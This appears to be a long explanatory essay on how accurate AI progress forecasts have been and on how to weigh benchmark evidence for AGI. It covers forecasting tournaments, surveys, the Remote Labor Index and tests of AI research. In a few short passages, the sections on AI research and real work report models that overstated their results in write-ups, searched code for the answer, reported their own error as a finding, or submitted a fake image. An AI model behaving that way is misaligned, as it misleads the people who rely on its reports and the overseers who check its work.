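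The scenario fits the rise from fully automated coding to superintelligence into 2027. If progress continues at 65% of the scenario's pace, that rise would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo adjusted this to mid-2028 to mid-2030 because they expected slower growth in computing power and staff.

The result of grading one's own forecast can depend on many small choices. When *AI 2027*'s forecasters graded theirs, averaging by category put progress at 58–66% of the predicted pace. Averaging the individual predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, because seven of the 15 concerned computing power. The forecasters published both results and preferred the lower ones, which were less favorable to them. The baseline also mattered. METR's time horizon was growing at 66% of the pace in the graph they had originally shown, but that graph contained an error. Compared with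 the graph they said they should have shown, the figure was 104%.

In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) put the pace at roughly 70–90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. By then they had removed the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, which included the SWE-bench miss, and the computing predictions for late 2025, which had mostly been on pace. The increase from the earlier 65% therefore reflects both faster progress and a different list of questions. Revising an estimate can also lower a score. One of the forecasters explained in a comment on the newsletter Second Thoughts that a very low score for how much AI speeds up research came mostly from a new estimate of the speed-up at the start of the scenario.

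The verdicts on the scenario's descriptive passages were lenient. The scenario said that programmers would give coding agents instructions through Slack or Teams. Lifland and Kokotajlo considered the spirit of this prediction correct, though the practice wasn't especially common. Another passage described how companies train AI to follow written rules. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* acknowledges that this was already true when the scenario was published. Easy passages like that make a scenario look more prescient than it was.

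The deeper weakness of grading by pace is that it assumes events are following the predicted course and measures only how far along they are. The scenario had the Chinese government combining the country's AI projects by mid-2026, which doesn't seem to have happened. A percentage of the predicted speed can't describe that kind of error. Different measures can also give opposite results. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's estimates that AI was already speeding up research at Anthropic by as much as the scenario had predicted for five months later.

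An outside grader has less reason to be generous, but their work still needs checking. *Situational Awareness a Two Year Scorecard* grades the forecasts of Leopold Aschenbrenner, who called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible", and usefully lists in advance what would change its grades. But it gives 2040 as the year by which surveyed AI researchers expected even odds of human-level AI, when the published figure for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was 2047.

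### Were company leaders only slightly too early?

Todd concludes that over the 18 months to October 2026, AI company leaders were mostly slightly too optimistic. He writes that someone who assumed that what they promised in six months would take six to 18 would have done "pretty well". Todd has a stake in the question because he argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility. But he also grades his own forecasts, and finds that his clear misses all predicted slower progress than actually occurred.

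The table applies his rule to four predictions by company leaders, allowing each up to three times as long as its latest deadline. The third and fourth come from Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*.

| Prediction | Latest original deadline | Deadline with three times the wait | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei: AI writes 90% of the code | September 2025 | September 2026 | True at Anthropic by October 2025, by his account; otherwise disputed |
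| Musk: AI smarter than any one human | April 2026 | April 2030 | Missed the original deadline |
| Amodei: AI better than almost all humans at almost all things | End of 2027 | Late 2033 | Open |
| Altman: AGI "probably" developed during Trump's term | January 2029 | January 2037 | Open |

Only the first prediction has passed both deadlines, and whether it came true depends on whose code counts. The rule may well hold for short-term predictions about products and programming, which can be tested within 18 months, but it has not yet had a real test on AGI. The older record is less encouraging. Simon and Newell's chess champion took almost four times as long as they expected, and we have already waited more than three times as long as Simon expected for machines that can do any work.

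Todd's rule can also be extended to longer forecasts in two ways, as a multiple of the predicted time or as a fixed delay. Something predicted in six months that takes 18 has taken three times as long as predicted, and it is 12 months late. If leaders' errors grow with the length of the forecast, the AGI Altman predicts could arrive as late as 2037 and still fit the pattern. If leaders are usually late by up to a year, however far ahead they predict, it should arrive by January 2030. The predictions that have come due so far covered periods too short to show which is right.

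## How well panels and tournaments have predicted AI progress

Few individual forecasters have given enough dated probabilities for anyone to score them properly. Panels and tournaments avoid this problem by asking many people for numerical forecasts on the same questions before anyone knows the answers. Some of their questions about AI now have answers. Participants nearly always expected AI to improve, but usually by less than it did.

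### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, 169 superforecasters and experts took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which covered dangers from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. They discussed the questions in teams and wrote down their reasons, and the organisers gave prizes for good explanations (Hadshar, 2023, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*). Participants made the last changes to their forecasts on October 31, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

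By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had reached their deadlines, including four about well-known tests of AI. The table shows the probability each group assigned to what happened, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

| AI result | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
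| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The AI experts did better than the superforecasters, but they also gave each of these results less than a 50% chance. All four results resulted from better language models, so the four misses are weaker evidence of bad judgement than four unrelated misses would be.

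The tournament's climate forecasts erred in the opposite direction, overestimating progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. In both fields, the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. The AI experts' advantage may therefore partly reflect a general tendency to expect fast progress in one's own field.

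Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Both were more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public, whose typical score would have been at about the 3rd percentile of the participants. The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's.

Predicting no change and assuming the current trend would continue each did at least as well as the individual forecasters. The group's median may have been slightly better than predicting no change, but it did not beat extending the trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. This makes the result less useful for AI, because "no change" is a good forecast for the number of nuclear wars but would have been far too low for MATH scores in 2022. The comparison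 also combines every subject, so it doesn't show how well extending the trend would have worked for AI alone.

### Predictions for 2025

AI Digest, which publishes explanations of AI progress, ran a survey from November 30, 2024 to January 20, 2025 that asked people to predict AI progress in 2025. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports that it had 421 respondents after filtering. Partway through, OpenAI announced o3, a model that raised the best score on one hard mathematics test from 2% to 24%, so people who responded after the announcement had much more information than those who responded before it.

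Most of the forecasters came from AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X, and they were hardly typical. Half expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030, and 90% expected it by 2040. Epoch AI compared the group's median forecasts with the results.

| Question | When the survey opened | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 = human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
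| SWE-bench Verified (programming problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

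The benchmark forecasts were good. FrontierMath scores rose twentyfold in about a year, and the median forecast was within a percentage point of the result. Respondents overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified, and their only large underestimate was on Cybench. After reading their explanations, Epoch AI suggests that some respondents guessed too low on Cybench because they thought about how hard the test was instead of extending its recent trend, and others because they thought companies would avoid publishing high scores that made their models look dangerous.

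The forecasts were furthest off on revenue, partly because the survey gave respondents an outdated figure of $4.7 billion when the true total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, but it grew almost fivefold. Even tripling the correct figure would have given $19.2 billion, more than $11 billion too low. The same respondents greatly overestimated the rise in public concern. They expected four or five times as many Americans to name technology as the country's biggest problem, but the share barely rose.

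Respondents also estimated the probability that OpenAI would raise its official ratings of how dangerous its models were. The medians were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for acting autonomously, and 30% for helping people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The median forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, about what answering 50% each time would score. A fourth question, about persuasion, can't be scored because OpenAI dropped the category.

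Respondents who expected HLMI after 2030 did slightly better than the rest, but Epoch AI found that the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Most of this later group expected HLMI in the 2030s, since 90% of all respondents expected it by 2040. Few respondents thought it would take until 2070.

### How LEAP's early forecasts have turned out

Respondents to the AI Digest survey followed AI closely, and most expected fast progress. The LEAP panel better reflects what a wider group of experts expected. The table gives four of the panel's forecasts, using figures from the Forecasting Research Institute, *Introducing LEAP* and Todd.

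| Subject | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard programming problems | Median expert: 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| FrontierMath | 23% of experts expected AI to have largely solved it by the end of 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
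| Share of work assisted by AI | Most panellists: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

The panel also underestimated progress on time horizons. It expected the figure to take more than eight months to slightly more than double from 1.5 hours, but Mythos nearly reached the forecast level before the survey closed.

A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's report pointed out that the programming result rested on only 15 problems, so each was worth almost seven percentage points. Before the survey, four models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. The new leader, GPT-5.2, solved five. Going from three to five is less dramatic than reaching a 2030 forecast within weeks, but the forecast was still much too low. According to Todd, the best score had reached 53% by the end of 2025.

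LEAP also collects forecasts about politics, which are harder to grade. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 25% chance that a government would restrict the release of an AI system by 2028. On June 12, 2026, shortly after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. This did not count as restricting a release because Anthropic had already released them. The forecast is still open, but most of the experts would probably have been surprised to hear in May that this would happen in June.

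These individual examples don't measure the whole panel's accuracy. Todd and the institute had reason to write about the forecasts that quickly proved too low. In 2026, a forecast for 2030 can already be proved too low but not yet too high, so some overestimates will show up only later. Todd may have made one himself as a LEAP panellist, when he forecast $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026. He now thinks this could be too optimistic.

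### A mathematics problem expected in 2054

AI researchers made the largest error. In the December 2024 wave of the AI Impacts survey, more than 1,000 researchers estimated when AI would solve a long-standing open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. Their median answer was about 2054, according to Todd. OpenAI solved a Millennium problem 21 months after the survey.

The previous wave's forecast was slightly closer. According to VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*, researchers in 2023 expected such a solution in 27 years, or about 2050. So researchers pushed back their forecast on this question by four years shortly before AI succeeded.

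They also misjudged which tasks were hard. In 2023 they gave 35 of 39 tasks at least an even chance of being feasible within ten years. The exceptions included solving a famous problem and proving theorems good enough for a top journal. They expected a robot to be able to wire a new house (17 years) before AI could prove those theorems (22 years), but the theorems seem to have come first.

Researchers whose median forecast was 2054 could still have given 2026 some chance. Suppose a researcher gave a 50% chance of a solution within 30 years, with the same chance each year until the problem was solved. That is about 2.3% a year, or 4% (one in 25) over 21 months. One event that she had given a 4% chance would not prove that she was badly calibrated. But this result came alongside many other underestimates, and the researchers had put mathematics among the last things AI would do.

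Other forecasters expected a solution earlier, but not this early. LEAP's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would substantially help to solve a Millennium problem by 2040, though a quarter of the experts gave at least 81% and another quarter gave 30% or less. On Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024), a crowd of only 17 forecasters gave a median date of December 2035 and a 26.5% chance of a solution before 2030. That question also requires the AI to work independently and the proof to appear in a peer-reviewed journal, which can happen years after the problem is solved.

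Todd says his estimate of 7% was so far off because he had expected a large gap between solving hard problems whose answers are already known, as in FrontierMath, and having new ideas. Many people who expect AGI to take decades have relied on a similar gap, so its absence in mathematics is more relevant to their forecasts than a few more points on a benchmark would be.

### Ranges that were too narrow

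Most of these studies compared a group's central forecast with the outcome. In *You should forecast the future of AI*, Nicholas Carlini (2024) instead tested whether people know how uncertain they should be. Many people he spoke to held confident opinions about AI, so he posed 30 questions about 2027 and 2030 to readers of his website, asking for a 90% range when the answer was a quantity.

Anyone unsure about a percentage could have answered "0 to 100", but few did. Some respondents were 90% confident that the most valuable AI companies would be worth between $300 billion and $500 billion, and OpenAI had reached the top of that range by October 2025. Carlini found overly narrow ranges throughout the survey, both among people who expected AGI to put everyone out of work and among those who thought language models would never be useful.

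Some answers were probably wrong on the day people gave them. A few respondents' highest guess for AI's performance in a programming contest was below the median human competitor, a level Carlini thought an existing model had already passed. Others gave ranges for the future price of using a model that excluded $1 per million tokens (pieces of words), though DeepSeek was already charging about that for a model nearly as good as the leading ones. These errors came more from not knowing how much progress AI had already made than from being bad at predicting it. An evaluator can check for this mistake before 2027 by asking a forecaster what the best current systems can do.

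Carlini's respondents were volunteers who read a technical blog, so they may not be typical. He also published his analysis before the questions resolved.

### Whether short-range accuracy carries over

The 2022 tournament was partly an attempt to check whether forecasters who do well on short-term questions, such as those for 2025, are better guides to long-term ones, such as those about AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 settled questions with the probabilities they gave to catastrophes by 2100, and the correlations were all close to zero. The most accurate quarter of participants did not hold noticeably different views about long-range risk from the least accurate quarter.

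Forecasters who were accurate on short-range questions did not lean towards one side, so we can't settle the argument by asking what they believe. This doesn't show that short-range skill is useless for long-range questions, because we would need to know who was right about 2100. The result also concerns catastrophes rather than the date of AGI, and 38 questions, most of them about other subjects, are a rough measure of anyone's skill at forecasting AI.

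Some of the tournament's longer-range forecasts can be scored in 2030. For example, superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and AI experts a 9% chance, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say by then that AGI exists. Hadshar reports that only five AI experts answered, so their figure is weak evidence of what AI experts in general thought.

A 2026 study of about a million settled questions on four forecasting platforms found that collective forecasts generally matched how often events happened across 12 fields, according to EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026). But it found systematic bias in some fields with especially serious consequences, so a crowd with a good general record may still be biased about AI.

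*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that specialised AI forecasters equal or beat the best people on standard questions, such as who will win an election. Researchers don't yet know how much of this skill remains on less standard questions. If an AI forecaster gives a date for AGI, its record on elections supports that date no more than a superforecaster's record would.

Accuracy may not even carry over between different kinds of question about AI. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. Kokotajlo correctly predicted that text generators would become chatbots and then agents, and he was about right on the computing power of the largest training run in 2024. He wrongly predicted that AI would produce a great surge of propaganda and that the internet would split into separate ideological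 worlds. Nardo expects politics, economics and culture to matter more from now on, which would make a good technical record less useful. That is a reason to trust such a record less on when governments will let companies deploy AGI than on when companies could build it.

Forecasts about the economy have held up better than those about benchmarks. In March 2025, Todd wrote that most of the economy would probably continue much as normal for a while, and like most forecasters he expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. There have been none. But this forecast was easy to get right, since the "no change" rule gives the same answer. Its success is also weak evidence about when AGI will arrive, because we would expect roughly normal GDP in 2026 whether AGI was two years away or thirty.

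### From beaten benchmarks to an earlier AGI

People who expect AGI soon often argue that it will arrive earlier than forecasters predict, because forecasters keep underestimating AI. This argument is reasonable when a forecaster's date depends on how fast benchmark scores rise, but weaker when the forecaster thinks something other than benchmark progress will take longer.

Suppose a forecaster believes that AGI must be able to solve hard, well-defined problems, which she expects AI to do by 2035, and manage long, messy projects without help, which she expects by 2050. She therefore forecasts AGI for 2050. If AI solves the hard problems in 2027 instead, her forecast stays at 2050 unless this also changes when she expects AI to manage messy projects. A colleague who expected messy projects by 2035 and hard problems by 2050 should move his AGI forecast from 2050 to 2035.

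Epoch AI contrasts Eli Lifland, who helped write *AI 2027*, with Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, who has argued that AGI is decades away. A large part of their disagreement is about how much benchmarks reveal about progress towards human-level AI. Even if scores rise exactly as Lifland expects, Erdil can accept the results and keep his forecast, but he should be able to name some other observation that would change his mind.

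The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has suggested that models become *impressive* as fast as people with short timelines predict, but *useful* only as fast as people with long timelines predict. If so, we would learn little about AGI from models beating benchmarks. Epoch AI thinks the 2025 survey mostly supports him, with revenue as a possible exception. Companies paid far more for AI than even a very optimistic group expected, presumably because it was useful. Revenue is therefore better evidence than test scores that AI is becoming able to do real work, although $30 billion in revenue is tiny compared with what the world pays office workers.

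Another difficulty is that forecasters learn from their mistakes. The tournament's 2022 forecasts almost certainly need correcting, but LEAP's experts gave their date of 2050 in spring 2026, after seeing how much AI had improved in 2025. Moving that date earlier because of 2025's surprises could correct the same error twice. But the experts had probably not corrected it completely, as their time-horizon forecast in the same survey suggests. The Millennium solution came four months after the survey, so they could not have taken it into account.

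It also isn't always clear which date needs correcting. Hadshar notes that in a survey after the 2022 tournament, about 26% of the superforecasters gave AGI at least an even chance by 2070, but about 38% agreed that it would arise by the end of 2072. Two extra years can't explain the difference. If a group's answers depend this much on the wording, anyone who says AGI will come "sooner than superforecasters think" should specify which answer they mean.

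The history since 2022 also limits how much an evaluator should raise her estimate when benchmark scores exceed forecasts. Forecasters were already underestimating MATH and MMLU scores in 2022, and AGI did not follow within four years. Such underestimates are therefore common even when AGI is not about to arrive. Suppose she thinks there is a 90% chance of seeing them if AGI is coming by the end of 2028 and a 60% chance if it isn't. Seeing them should then multiply her odds of AGI by that date by 1.5, which would raise the 2.7% given by Laplace's rule to about 4%.

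Evidence about AI research could move her further, at least for a forecast of a superhuman AI researcher (SAR). In the report that led Lifland and colleagues to bring their dates forward, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. That estimate concerns the work an SAR would have to do. But METR would not be surprised by any overall speed-up between 1.3 and 3 times. If the same 80% share applied across that range, AI would be speeding up progress by only about a quarter at the low end, but making it about two and a half times as fast at the high end.

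## Checking whether the tested abilities cover human cognitive work

Benchmarks cover far fewer abilities than a prediction of AGI does, and the tested tasks aren't a random sample of cognitive work. Test designers prefer tasks that a computer can grade, such as problems with one right answer. But much of an office job consists of deciding what to do next, noticing that a client is unhappy, or explaining something to a particular reader.

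Psychologists can't observe memory or intelligence directly, so they infer these abilities, which they call constructs, from how people perform on tasks. *AI Evaluation* (2014) treats machines' abilities as constructs too, and tasks as the instruments for measuring them. A test has construct validity if it measures the ability that people use it to measure. A spelling test might give a teacher a rough idea of how well her pupils write, since children who read a lot tend to spell and write well. The same test wouldn't show how well a spellchecker writes, because a spellchecker would get full marks without being able to write a sentence.

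Exams designed for people can mislead us about AI. A law firm can assume that a graduate with excellent marks will remember yesterday's meeting, but it can't assume this about an AI with the same marks. Each of the AI's abilities therefore needs its own test.

A model can also score high because a test's questions or answers were in its training data, a problem called contamination. Sarma and colleagues report evidence of contamination across widely used tests. Evaluators can guard against it by rewording the questions, keeping them secret or replacing them every month. Some tests have other faults. In its latest verdicts on benchmark quality, published in October 2026, Epoch AI verified one benchmark, judged three flawed and lacked the information to judge four others (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

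### What an average can hide

Suppose two AI systems take tests of ten abilities. The first scores 80% on every test. The second scores 100% on eight and zero on the other two, which are remembering new information and interpreting images. Both average 80%, but the second can't do any job that requires remembering last week's decisions or reading a chart.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) presents a scoring system meant to make such gaps visible. It defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", and measures this using ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by studying how people's scores on different tests vary together. Each ability is worth ten points, and 100 points means AGI.

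| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The total score more than doubled in two years, but GPT-5 was no better than GPT-4 at storing memories. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that an AI could score 90 in total and still have a kind of amnesia, so they recommend publishing the score for each ability along with the total. Developers partly work around the memory problem by giving a model long documents to reread each time. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that this takes a lot of computation and fails on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated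 context.

Gary Marcus and Eric Schmidt both helped write this definition, although they disagreed sharply about AI mathematicians. But *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) criticises it and proposes a score that penalises uneven abilities, which lowers GPT-5's total from 57% to about 24%. Which figure to use depends on whether strengths can compensate for weaknesses. Excellent mathematics may make up for slow reading, but not for having no memory of the project.

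Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that other weights would be reasonable and that their example questions are specific to English. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) points out that they also left out six physical or sensory abilities from an earlier list of 16. This omission is appropriate for a claim about cognitive work but not for one about all work. Validity is a deeper problem, because abilities that form a natural group in people may not do so in machines. A score of 100 also wouldn't show that AI could do most jobs, since a well-educated adult isn't necessarily a competent accountant.

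The summary on the definition's official website still gives scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so anyone who cites 57% as the current level is describing a model from 2025. Hendrycks and colleagues thought reaching 100% within a year was unlikely, but without a newer score we can't tell how close the best models came.

Recent models still have uneven results. In *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* ("What would count as AGI really arriving?"), the Chinese commentator 吴 (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath and 72.6% on a computer-use test, but only 41.4% on an office-automation test. These percentages can't be compared directly, since 41% on a very hard test could be better than most people would manage. We would need human scores on the same tests to know which results show a weakness.

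### The strongest evidence on each side

| Evidence | Task | Who or what judges the work | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open mathematics problems | Prove or disprove famous conjectures | Mathematicians and proof-checking software | Several solved in 2026 |
| Remote Labor Index | Complete 240 freelance projects | People acting as a reasonable client | 2.5% acceptable in October 2025, 41.3% in November 2026 |
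| InnovationEval | Invent a training method for AI | Improvement compared with a recent human method | 15% of the human method's gain |
| Two unpublished papers | Answer the papers' research questions | The papers' own authors | Both attempts rejected |
| Epoch AI's staff tasks | Do 11 realistic tasks from Epoch AI's work | The standards for human employees | 65% of requirements met |

The mathematics results are the hardest to dismiss. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, according to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026). That month OpenAI also released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about the limits of efficient computation. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture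 for years, said the proof contains a completely new construction. A model can't have memorised a proof that nobody had found, so contamination doesn't explain these results. They are also strong evidence against the view that AI can't have new ideas.

Still, software can check a mathematical proof line by line, so an AI can make many attempts and discard the ones that fail. Most work has no such check, and a manager choosing a strategy, for example, can't test each option this way. We also hear much more about the problems that AI solved than about how many it tried. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), 25 Fields Medal winners accepted that AI can solve major problems but argued that solving them is only a proxy for understanding. This objection about construct validity is a good reason to doubt that AI can do everything a mathematician does, but it doesn't make the proofs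 less impressive as problem-solving.

The Remote Labor Index, introduced by Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues in *Remote Labor Index* (2025), is closer to ordinary work because it uses real projects from freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork. According to *AI打工大排行* (2026), an account of the July 2026 results by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, the 240 projects cover 23 fields, including architecture, video and data analysis, and the median project took a person 11.5 hours. An AI receives the client's brief and files. Human reviewers then compare its work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

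Claude Fable 5 reached 16.1% in July. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Part of the improvement by July came from a better setup rather than from the models themselves. The testers had added a second agent that inspected the work like a demanding client and sent it back for corrections. Fable 5 could also spend up to $150 per project, while the other models could spend $50. That part of the improvement is still real, because an employer could use the same setup.

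Failed attempts also raise the cost of each acceptable result. The projects were worth about $600 each on average. If Fable 5 had spent the full $150 on every attempt, each acceptable result would have cost about $930 (150/0.161). With the same budget and a 41.3% success rate, it would cost about $360. Both figures leave out the pay of whoever picks out the acceptable results, a job AI can't yet do reliably. The AI reviewers that the testers tried overrated GPT-5.5's work almost threefold. In one project, GPT-5.5 had submitted a fake image that a reviewer could detect only by opening the 3D model.

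A pass on the Remote Labor Index shows that an AI can take a complete project from the brief to the finished files. It doesn't show that the AI can work out what the client needs, which is a large part of many jobs, because someone has already done that and written the brief. The projects also involve 72 types of file, so an AI that understands the work may still fail because it struggles with specialised software.

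### Two tests of AI research

Research automation matters most for predictions of a superhuman AI researcher (SAR). *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, a test in which Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips. The models had to invent a better method for post-training, the later stage when developers refine a model's abilities. The models had no internet access and had never seen the recent paper by human researchers that set the standard.

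On a generous assessment, Sol achieved 35% of the human method's improvement. But its method was slower, and its share fell to 15% after Epoch AI adjusted for training time. Fable 5's method didn't help. Both models repeated almost identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and both overstated the success and originality of their results in their write-ups.

Two newer models had probably seen the human paper in training, so the test was contaminated for them. GPT-6 Astra even searched the provided code for the method's abbreviation. Neither model fully solved the task, which suggests that carrying out the idea was difficult, as well as coming up with it.

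However, Epoch AI compared the models with one successful paper rather than with a group of researchers who attempted the same task. Many human researchers would presumably have failed to invent anything as good. These models couldn't match a good discovery on demand, but we can't infer from this how they compare with a typical researcher.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) left more decisions to the AI. They took the central questions from two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and additional computing for experiments. The papers' authors then graded the agents' work as if reviewing it for a leading conference. They gave one agent's work 2 out of 6 and the other's 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

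The agents did the engineering well. They fixed crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments, although 9 of 11 collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors. Their judgement was much worse. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. When AI reviewers criticised their papers, the agents added caveats instead of rethinking the research. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. Another run with GPT-5.6 Sol had almost all the same problems.

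Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the work. The reviewers had spent months on their own answers, while the agents had six days. No human team attempted the questions under the same conditions. Kirgis and colleagues add that they don't know how much progress at leading AI companies depends on open-ended research. If most of that progress comes from improving measured scores, an SAR could arrive before AI can reliably write a good conference paper.

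AI models show a similar weakness in judgement on ordinary office tasks. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) found in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the requirements on average, but Epoch AI would have rejected or revised every piece of work. In one experiment, Astra set a limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer, and it then reported this as a finding about the models being tested. A month later, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that these newer models didn't meet that standard either.

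All these failures may soon be out of date. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on the benchmark's unfamiliar games. GPT-6 Astra later reached 62.7% with the standard harness. A critic who cites a failure should check which model failed and whether anyone has repeated the test.

Evaluators should also check which tasks a claim of success covers. The writer Ethan Mollick called Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), he defines AGI as matching most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer. He says this definition excludes most actual jobs, in which using a computer is only one task among many.

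### What adoption can tell us

A company may be unable to use a capable AI because of the law, its insurance or records that nobody has digitised. Such barriers could explain why most offices still employ the same people, which sceptics sometimes cite as a reason to doubt AI's ability. Some researchers argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on institutions than on AI's ability. Even the Remote Labor Index's testers had to stop after 218 of the 240 projects in July because US export controls interrupted their work with Fable 5.

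Suppose an evaluator wants to judge whether a new AI can do everything a bookkeeper does. If it can, she might still see a 90% chance that most companies employ bookkeepers six months after it goes on sale. If it can't, she might put that chance at 99%. Seeing that most companies still employ bookkeepers should therefore multiply her odds that the AI can do the job by only about 0.91 (0.90/0.99). Now suppose the AI has been on sale for ten years at a tenth of a bookkeeper's wage. If it can do the job, she might see only a 20% chance that most companies still employ bookkeepers. Seeing that they do would then multiply her odds by about 0.2 (0.20/0.99), which is much stronger evidence that the AI can't do the job.

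Slow adoption is also better evidence about AI's abilities when people have a good reason to use AI, are free to do so and have tried it. It is much weaker evidence in an office that has never tried AI. Epoch AI meets all three conditions. It partly automated basic chart-making once Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first attempt, but it still needs people for the tasks the models failed.

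Freelance markets should also respond quickly to AI, since clients can change whom they hire from one project to the next. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that demand was shifting and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and more hours. This suggests that AI is changing freelance work without simply replacing freelancers. But other projects may be disappearing as these grow, so the study can't show how much of the work AI could do alone.

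Fast adoption does not show that AI can do whole tasks. Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that near-daily use of AI has more than doubled, but people will use a tool every day even if it does only half of a task and they do the rest.

### Questions to ask about any result

An evaluator can ask the same five questions about any cited result. For example, the claim that AI now has better research judgement than human experts could refer to *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), in which Claude Opus 5.5 did better than the experts at designing and interpreting experiments.

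- Which tasks did the AI do? TasteVal has eight AI research problems, and the researcher running the test had already chosen them. Finding a problem worth solving is also part of research judgement, but the test leaves it out. To see what else is missing, an evaluator could use Epoch AI's list of more than sixty tasks involved in AI research.
- Compared with whom? Sherburn recruited 24 experts, with at least two for each problem, and used the best expert attempt on each. That is a higher standard than the average expert, but the best of about three people may be well below the best in the field.
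- At what cost? Opus 5.5 cost about a thirtieth as much per run as the experts did on average. It also reached their level with less than half the computing time for experiments. Both results would matter to a company deciding whether to use it.
- With what help? A separate AI agent wrote the code and ran the experiments, so the score doesn't show whether Opus 5.5 could have done the whole project alone.
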